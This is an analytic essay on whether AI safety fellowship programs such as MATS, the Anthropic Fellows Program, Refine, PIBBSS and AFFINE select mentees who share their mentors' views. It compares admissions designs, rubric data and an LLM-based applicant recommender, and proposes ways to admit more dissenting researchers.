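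By analogy, a program could fill its streams with convinced believers or let the streams work in isolation, but doing both would risk producing several schools of thought that never resolve their disagreements. Like-minded selection brings in convinced believers, so a program that permits it has more reason to make its streams talk to each other. The analogy has limits, since other philosophers of science have found that restricting communication helps mostly with hard problems and can slow research badly. Zollman (2025), surveying the field, calls the relationship between network structure and belief quite complex.

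### Agreement as a virtue

Cremer (2020), in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, argued that agreement had become a qualification in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. Its organizations openly looked for "value-aligned" people. She accepted that this is efficient, because people who agree spend less time arguing about basics and reach their next goal sooner.

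She thinks the drawbacks come later. The movement faces unanswered questions, so it will make mistakes and needs people who notice them. In her experience, the movement welcomed minor disagreement but tended to treat disagreement about central premises as a sign that someone wasn't aligned. Leaders then funded and hired people who thought like them, and people who felt they didn't fit left or never joined. Some members told her they kept their criticisms quiet because they feared losing respect or funding.

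Cremer's best numerical evidence concerns ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favored consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Cremer acknowledges that the gap may exist because consequentialism is correct, or because of selection, shared reading or groupthink. One commenter suggested a more mundane explanation, self-selection, since a movement about producing the best outcomes will naturally attract consequentialists.

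She acknowledges that her case rests mostly on her own experience between 2015 and 2020, that data on how people in the movement think are sparse, and that too much variety can also make a group dysfunctional. She asked the movement to find out how much agreement is useful. One commenter replied that a new community should start homogeneous and broaden later, since a group that starts vague may never attract talent or converge on anything. Another saw the movement as an interest group that speaks up for future generations, and considered efficiency a virtue in such a group. The first reply fits a new agenda well, but the second is less helpful for alignment research, which still has to find out what works.

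According to *What actually is "value-alignment"?*, a later essay on the same movement, people who use the word "aligned" usually mean committed to a particular package of views, not just to the goal of doing the most good. A fellowship that requires commitment to reducing catastrophic risk could also end up requiring particular views if selectors began to treat belief in one account of the risk as proof of commitment.

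In 2023, MATS responded to a related worry, that fellows would defer to their mentors and stop examining important assumptions. It said it tells fellows to "download but don't defer", which means learning how the mentor sees the problem without simply adopting that view. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to write a research plan explaining what threat the project addressed and how it would help. Seminars presented opposing views, and several fellows had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

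MATS also tried to mix streams in housing and discussion groups, although fellows usually shared an office with their own stream. It pointed out that fellows spend far more time with their peers than with their mentors. Mixing streams is a sensible response to both conversion and isolation. It also reduces the harm from like-minded selection within streams, because a fellow whose streammates all agree can still argue with people from other streams.

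The benefit of mixing depends on the range of views in the cohort, however. If the cohort is split evenly between A and B, an A-holder in a discussion group with five people from other streams has about a 97% chance of meeting at least one B-holder. If 80% of mentors hold A and 90% of each mentor's fellows share the mentor's view, the cohort is 74% A and the chance falls to about 78%. A B-holder in such a group is also more likely to be the only one, with nobody to help argue for B.

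## Do agenda-agnostic admissions counter it?

Agenda-agnostic programs admit people without regard to the agenda or framing they favor, which might stop mentors from filling the field with people who agree with them. Some programs review all applicants before mentors choose, some match people with mentors only after admitting them, and a few don't involve a mentor's agenda. Framing can still have an influence at a different point in each design, and nobody has measured whether any of them leads to a wider range of views.

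### Central review before mentors choose

In summer 2026, MATS scored almost every applicant on common rubrics before mentors made their choices, but the mentors still decided whom to rank, which limits what central review can achieve. In the earlier example, like-minded people made up half of the applicants but got about 63% of the places because mentors gave them a small bonus. If a central review measured skill perfectly and passed only the best third of applicants, like-minded applicants would still get 63% of the places, because the mentors would have turned down everyone the review removed. The mix would change only if the reviewers made part of the final choice or hid applicants' views from the mentors.

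Central review can also add filters. The theory-of-change score would filter applicants by their views across the whole program if MATS used it as a screen. In 2026, the relevance discount already cut an applicant's research skills score by up to 40% if their experience was far from the topics of the chosen streams.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* calls the discount's multipliers of 1, 0.85 and 0.60 "essentially optimal" because no alternative raised the AUC by more than 0.01. But the AUC measures how well the composite predicts which applicants mentors rank. If mentors prefer people with familiar experience, a discount that matches their preference will look optimal whether or not those people do better research. MATS also tested only multipliers between 0.4 and 0.7 for distant experience, so the analysis can't show what would happen without the discount.

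The discount depends on applicants' research topics, not their beliefs. A skeptic who has worked on interpretability for years gets full credit at an interpretability stream, while an ecologist who finds the agenda entirely convincing gets 60%. The discount therefore doesn't keep out informed skeptics from within the field, but it does disadvantage newcomers from other fields, who may be more likely than insiders to bring an unfamiliar framing.

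MATS also used a language model to compare each application with a description of the stream's work and give one of four recommendations. The stream could see the recommendation but didn't have to follow it. These results are from MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?*, and the last column is calculated from the counts.

| Model's recommendation | Applications to a stream | Ranked by that stream | Share ranked |
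|---|---|---|---|
| Strong advance | 2,058 | 122 | 5.9% |
| Lean advance | 6,282 | 129 | 2.1% |
| Lean reject | 801 | 6 | 0.7% |
| Strong reject | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The model recommended advancing the applicant in 8,340 of the 9,143 cases, or 91%. Those cases included 97.7% of the rankings that streams eventually made. But streams ranked only 3.0% of the applicants the model recommended advancing, hardly more than the 2.8% they ranked overall, so the advice narrowed the field very little. MATS considers the recommendations to reject highly accurate because streams ranked so few of those applicants, but rejecting applicants at random would also have been right 97% of the time.

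A few streams were exceptions. The model recommended rejecting 242 of the 295 applicants to Peter Henderson's stream and 82 of the 130 applicants to Forethought's. Henderson's stream still ranked two of those 242.

The model's strongest recommendations were also more informative than the rest, since they covered 23% of applications but 47% of rankings. The model may have favored applicants who described their work in the stream's own terms, or it may have recognized relevant skills. Mentors could see the model's advice, so it is unclear how much it influenced their choices.

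The recommendations also let in some people whom the composite would have excluded. According to MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 118 empirical applicants reached mentors this way, not counting those recommended only for Nanda's stream. Streams ranked 13 of them, or 11%, compared with 19% of all empirical applicants at that stage. Another 14 people advanced because they scored in the top tenth on a standard coding test, and streams ranked five of them. A coding test doesn't measure whether someone has worked on the right topic, so it could be a useful way in for outsiders, but 14 people is too small a sample to be confident.

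Central review also rejected 14 people who had trained with Nanda, but streams still ranked 8 of them, about the same proportion as among the trainees who passed (5 of 9). MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* attributes most of the 8 rankings to Nanda's separate process, so they don't show that other mentors overruled the central review. Nanda had probably seen weeks of these people's research, which is better evidence than an application form. But a mentor with a separate selection process can bypass central review for good or bad reasons.

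The effect of central review on the quality of fellows' work is unknown, because the summer program had not begun when MATS did its analysis. MATS had already centralized part of the review for winter 2026 and reports no visible jump in quality. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10, as in the previous three cohorts. The ratings do not indicate whether the range of fellows' views changed, since nobody recorded what the fellows believed.

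MATS recommends that later rounds point out to mentors which applicants have a reference from an AI safety organization. This might help mentors find good people, but it would also draw their attention to applicants who already have connections in the field, which could even strengthen the influence of familiarity.

### Admitting people first and matching them later

A program can go further and postpone the choice of mentor until after admission. The megastream that Anthropic and OpenAI shared at MATS in summer 2026 did this on a small scale. MATS told applicants that one application would go to all the megastream's mentors, though they could name the ones they preferred. Fellows got a main mentor only after the week of pitches and trials, and that mentor was whoever had pitched the project they joined. Fellows could also pitch projects.

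In this design, mentors can't fill their own places with people who agree with them. Fellows may still sort themselves by framing, but the mix of people admitted limits how much they can. In the earlier program, 80% of mentors hold framing A and applicants are evenly split between A and B. Mentors with a strong preference for agreement produce a cohort that is 74% A, and only 10% of the fellows working with A-holders disagree with their mentor.

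If the program instead admits people first and ignores their framing, the cohort is 50% A. Suppose all the fellows then try to join a like-minded mentor. In a cohort of 100, there are 50 B-holders but only 20 places with mentors who hold B. The other 30 have to work with mentors who hold A, and they make up 37.5% of those mentors' 80 fellows. Neutral admission therefore guarantees some disagreement within streams whenever mentors' views are more lopsided than applicants' views. If half the mentors held B, though, every fellow could work with a mentor who shared their view.

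The guarantee also depends on neutral admissions, which are hard to achieve when the people running them share a framing. The megastream ranked applicants like any other stream, so its members' shared assumptions could still affect who got in.

The Anthropic Fellows Program follows the same order on a larger scale, with more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Anthropic wrote when announcing it that safe AI development needed "a diversity of perspectives" and that it was just as interested in people new to the field. Anthropic says applicants for the 2026 cohorts went through reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion before any were matched with mentors. Mentors now pitch their ideas to the fellows, who choose a project and shape it with their mentors over four months.

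The projects pitched to fellows limit the range of framings they can choose from. Fellows work on empirical questions that fit Anthropic's research priorities, such as overseeing capable models, interpretability and AI control. Someone who thinks alignment needs new mathematics could be admitted on technical ability but would find few suitable projects. Researchers at Anthropic disagree about how hard alignment will be, though, so two pitches on the same topic could rest on different framings.

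Admission isn't entirely neutral, either. The job posting lists motivation to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI among the signs of a good fit, along with interest in a full-time job at Anthropic. An applicant who thinks companies like Anthropic make those risks worse could do well on every technical test and still not want to work there. Anthropic has reason to care whether fellows want to stay, since it reports that over 35% of past fellows later joined full-time.

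#### Laboratory rotations

American doctoral programs in biology have long admitted students before matching them with a supervisor. In top biomedical programs, a committee chooses the students, and program leaders mentor them while they consider which laboratory to join. *A comparison of best practices for doctoral training* notes that these programs rarely admit a student for a particular laboratory. Students commonly do rotations, working in several laboratories before "mutually settling" on one, as *How to write a successful graduate school application* puts it.

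Because the choice is mutual, supervisors can still choose people like themselves at the end of a rotation. *The 2025 ISCB Overton Prize Award*, a profile of the researcher James Zou, describes how he has potential students do a small project with him for two to three months to find out whether he and they have compatible research styles, tastes and interests. Other members of the laboratory may also influence the choice, since *Suggestions on leading an academic research laboratory group* advises heads of laboratories to ask their group about a rotating student before recruiting that person.

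Rotations still have two advantages over choosing from applications. A student turned down by one laboratory stays in the program and can try another, whereas a MATS applicant turned down by every stream doesn't get in. The supervisor has also seen the student work for months before choosing. Montoya and colleagues' meta-analysis of attraction studies suggests that similarity affects liking less once people have interacted, so a choice made after a rotation may depend less on first impressions of agreement. Zou credits his system with bringing in students from diverse research backgrounds, but this is one supervisor's impression, and students from different backgrounds can hold the same beliefs.

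There is little research on what different ways of matching achieve. *Choosing to succeed?*, a study of how doctoral students choose supervisors, notes that earlier research links good supervision to students' satisfaction and progress, but that few studies have looked at how students end up with their supervisors. A 12-week fellowship is too short for two-month rotations anyway, so the megastream's week of trying out projects is about as close as it can get.

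#### A rubric for physics applicants

Better data on rubrics come from the physics department at Michigan State University. From 2018, its admissions committee rated applicants as low, medium or high on 18 criteria to make admissions fairer. *Rubric-based holistic review* (2021) gives the weights: 25% each for academic preparation, research and personal qualities such as perseverance, 15% for fit with the program, and 10% for standardized tests. Two of the four criteria for fit concerned research, one rating the match with the department's programs and the other the match with particular professors. Raters left the match with professors blank for 32% of applicants, far more often than any other criterion.

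After the scoring, representatives of each research area listed the applicants they wanted, based on how many openings the area had. These lists mostly followed the scores. Some raters wanted the department to sort applicants by research area at the start, so that specialists would do the scoring too, and the department was getting software that would make this possible. Sorting applicants this way would presumably improve the judgments of technical quality, but it would also give each area more control over who joined it.

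The department's own researchers, Young, Verboncoeur and colleagues (2021), trained models to predict admission from 512 applications from before the rubric was introduced and 511 from after it, in *Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions approaches*. The AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.63, so decisions had become harder to predict from grades, test scores and similar information. When the researchers accounted for overlap between these factors, the useful predictors were the physics test and grades before the change, and the physics test and the applicant's proposed research area after it.

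Research area may have gained importance because some areas had more openings than others. The later model also predicted poorly, so any ranking of its factors is less reliable. Still, one would expect this result if the rubric reduced the weight of grades while specialists continued to choose applicants for their own areas.

Weissman (2023), a critic of the study, agrees that the rubric changed who got in. In *Comment on "Rubric-based holistic review represents a change from traditional graduate admissions"*, he read the individual scores off the published graphs and found that only about 4% of the scores of students admitted under the old system fell below the cutoffs for the lowest tenth of students admitted under the rubric. The rubric therefore seems to have made it easier for people with low grades or test scores to get in, as its designers had hoped.

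But when Young and colleagues gave a model all 18 rubric ratings, its AUC was only 0.66. Weissman infers that factors outside the rubric must have strongly influenced decisions, and suggests that applicants' sex and ethnicity may have been among them. Openings in each research area were another factor outside the rubric, and inconsistent scoring would also have made decisions harder to predict.

For fellowships, this suggests that a rubric can weaken a filter it was designed to weaken, such as test scores, without changing specialists' preferences. To reduce a preference for like-minded people, the rubric would have to apply when mentors choose mentees.

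### Programs without a mentor's agenda

Refine, a three-month program that the AI safety company Conjecture ran in 2022, was designed to produce researchers who didn't think like the established ones. Its founder wrote in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022) that people who learn the field from an established researcher absorb "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what the problem consists of, and then find it hard to explore a very different approach. He therefore acted as a generalist mentor to all the participants, and tried to see the value and the flaws in almost any idea they had. When selecting them, he put resourcefulness first, access to unusual ideas second and understanding of alignment third.

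Participants spent two weeks discussing the philosophy of science and ways of thinking about alignment, then ten weeks proposing ideas and getting feedback. They still encountered established framings. Before the program began, they read five essays by well-known alignment researchers, including Hubinger and Soares. The founder had picked the essays to show different views, but he also wanted to steer participants toward what he considered the core questions. Five established researchers, including Hubinger and Kosoy, agreed to evaluate at least some of the results, so a participant with a strange idea would eventually have to interest people with more familiar ones.

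In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, the program's founder reports that none of the five participants achieved the goal of a radically different agenda. Two were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from existing approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment. Other benefits included about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, and all five participants said they would highly recommend the program.

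The founder mainly blamed too little focus on the goal. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (members of an online community interested in reasoning and AI), which attracted applicants who were alike in many ways and left no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas, correct their mistakes, tolerate the difficulties of independent research and start conceptual work at once. Every participant needed to improve in at least one of these respects.

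He also criticized the program itself, wishing he had started with a broad tour of existing research and exercises in finding holes in models of alignment. He had set out to protect people from established assumptions, but concluded that they needed to know the established work sooner. This fits the distinction between knowing a framing and accepting it, since people have to understand a view before they can depart from it.

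Refine is weak evidence that such programs can't work. If each participant had had a 30% chance of producing a radically different agenda, all five would still have failed about one time in six. The founder was also writing only a few weeks after the program ended. When a reader asked whether MATS or any other program had figures on producing conceptual researchers, the founder didn't know of any that Refine could be compared with.

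He also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new directions, arguing that it leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. By then he preferred to work on that question with his own team at Conjecture, and he thought other people were better at building the field. So his decision not to run Refine again was partly a choice to do other work.

PIBBSS, a fellowship that began in 2022, deals with Refine's recruitment problem by looking for researchers in other fields. For its winter 2026–27 round in Cape Town, it invited people with doctoral-level research experience in subjects from neuroscience and evolutionary biology to linguistics and the humanities. Applicants don't need a project. In three rounds of interviews, they discuss their interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor.

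This brings in people whom alignment mentors might never otherwise meet. But applicants are matched with mentors before final decisions, so mentors' preferences can affect who gets in, much as they do at MATS. The organization behind the fellowship, now called PrincInt, described its summer 2026 round as pairing researchers from other fields with AI safety mentors, so the mentors usually aren't outsiders themselves. Refine's founder thought PIBBSS had a more diverse cohort than other programs, although it too had trouble recruiting from the social sciences. It is unknown whether its fellows kept their unfamiliar assumptions after working with a mentor.

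AFFINE, a month-long seminar in the Czech countryside in spring 2026, did not use single-mentor supervision. In *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026), its organizers asked for highly skilled people in fields such as mathematics and philosophy, and considered a "blank slate" in AI safety "fine and good". They also wanted people who would care about saving the world if they thought human extinction was likely. This criterion selects for values without requiring a belief about the risk, so an informed skeptic who considers extinction very unlikely can still meet it.

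The 30 participants learned mostly from each other, using an app to announce which topics they could explain. Nineteen mentors also gave talks, workshops or advice. The organizers thought that having a single mentor discourages people from taking initiative, and that there aren't enough good mentors.

But the seminar had a strong framing. The organizers chose topics based on their belief that the field lacks the basic concepts it needs and that much current work concerns systems far weaker than the ones that matter. They also promised not to judge participants on output, but AFFINE reports that people didn't believe this and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted. In the end, the organizers told participants they were there for "ambitious, holistic theory work" and not for anything empirical. Although participants had no mentor to disagree with, anyone who thought experiments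 on current models were the best way forward would have been at odds with the whole program.

In a later funding proposal, AFFINE listed "frame-rejection" among the aims of the seminar. People who reject the assumptions of mainstream empirical research can become more independent, or they can adopt the organizers' assumptions instead. Participants rated the seminar's effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6 out of 10, but a high rating would be expected in either case. A survey of their views before and after the seminar would have shown whether those views had diverged or converged.

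### What one mentor can do

Mentors can't usually change how a program admits people, but they can change what they ask applicants and how they fill their own places. The easiest step is to ask applicants for the best objection to the agenda, as Hubinger did. A mentor who has already rejected an objection may underrate it, so ideally a colleague who doubts the agenda would grade the answers too. AFFINE's experience suggests that applicants may doubt that an invitation to disagree is sincere and offer a harmless criticism instead. The mentor could make the invitation more credible by publishing an objection they find hard to answer. No one has published a test of whether this question leads mentors to admit more dissenters, or whether people who answer it well do better research later.

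A mentor can make a firmer commitment by reserving one place for a strong applicant who rejects the mentor's framing. How much skill the mentor gives up depends on how many such people apply. Suppose that 100 people apply for three places and that skill follows a bell curve. The third-best applicant will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average. If 50 of the applicants reject the framing, the best of them will typically be about 2.2 above average, so the mentor gives up no skill by reserving the place. If only ten do, the best of them will be about 1.5 above average, and the mentor gives up roughly 0.4 standard deviations of skill in one of the three places.

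Reserved places have practical problems, too. Applicants who hear about one may pretend to disagree, so the mentor should judge dissent from answers given before anyone knew about the reserved place. A lone dissenter may also keep quiet, especially if the mentor later decides who gets an extension. No program appears to have tried reserving places for dissenters, so there is no evidence on whether they improve a stream's research.

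Mentors can also give fellows more say over what they work on. For autumn 2026, some MATS mentors told fellows not to expect to pursue their own research ideas. Another planned to offer about five projects and would consider fellows' proposals if they "align with my research interests". Redwood Research, which works on AI control, assigns projects by default but is open to pitches. A mentor who requires proposals to match their interests could waive that requirement for one project per round, provided they knew enough about the topic to supervise it. The differences between streams would make it possible to compare how varied their projects are, but nobody has published such a comparison.

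A mentor with more time could choose mentees after working with them, as supervisors do at the end of a rotation. Nanda's two-week research sprint is the nearest equivalent at MATS. The evidence for this approach is indirect because it comes from studies of liking rather than selection. A long trial also excludes people who can't take time off.

Having someone from another agenda read the final few applications would also help, because they may notice when the mentor is mistaking agreement for quality. The physics committee did something similar when it asked for reports from a rival camp, but it was judging grants, and observers didn't record whether its decisions improved.

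A program could test reserved places by randomly assigning willing mentors to two groups. If 40 mentors volunteered, 20 would give their last place to the best dissenting applicant, and the other 20 would fill it as usual. Researchers from several agendas would then grade the work of the 40 fellows admitted to these places, without knowing who was in which group. A trial of this size would reliably detect only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations. Combining four such rounds would lower that threshold to about 0.45.
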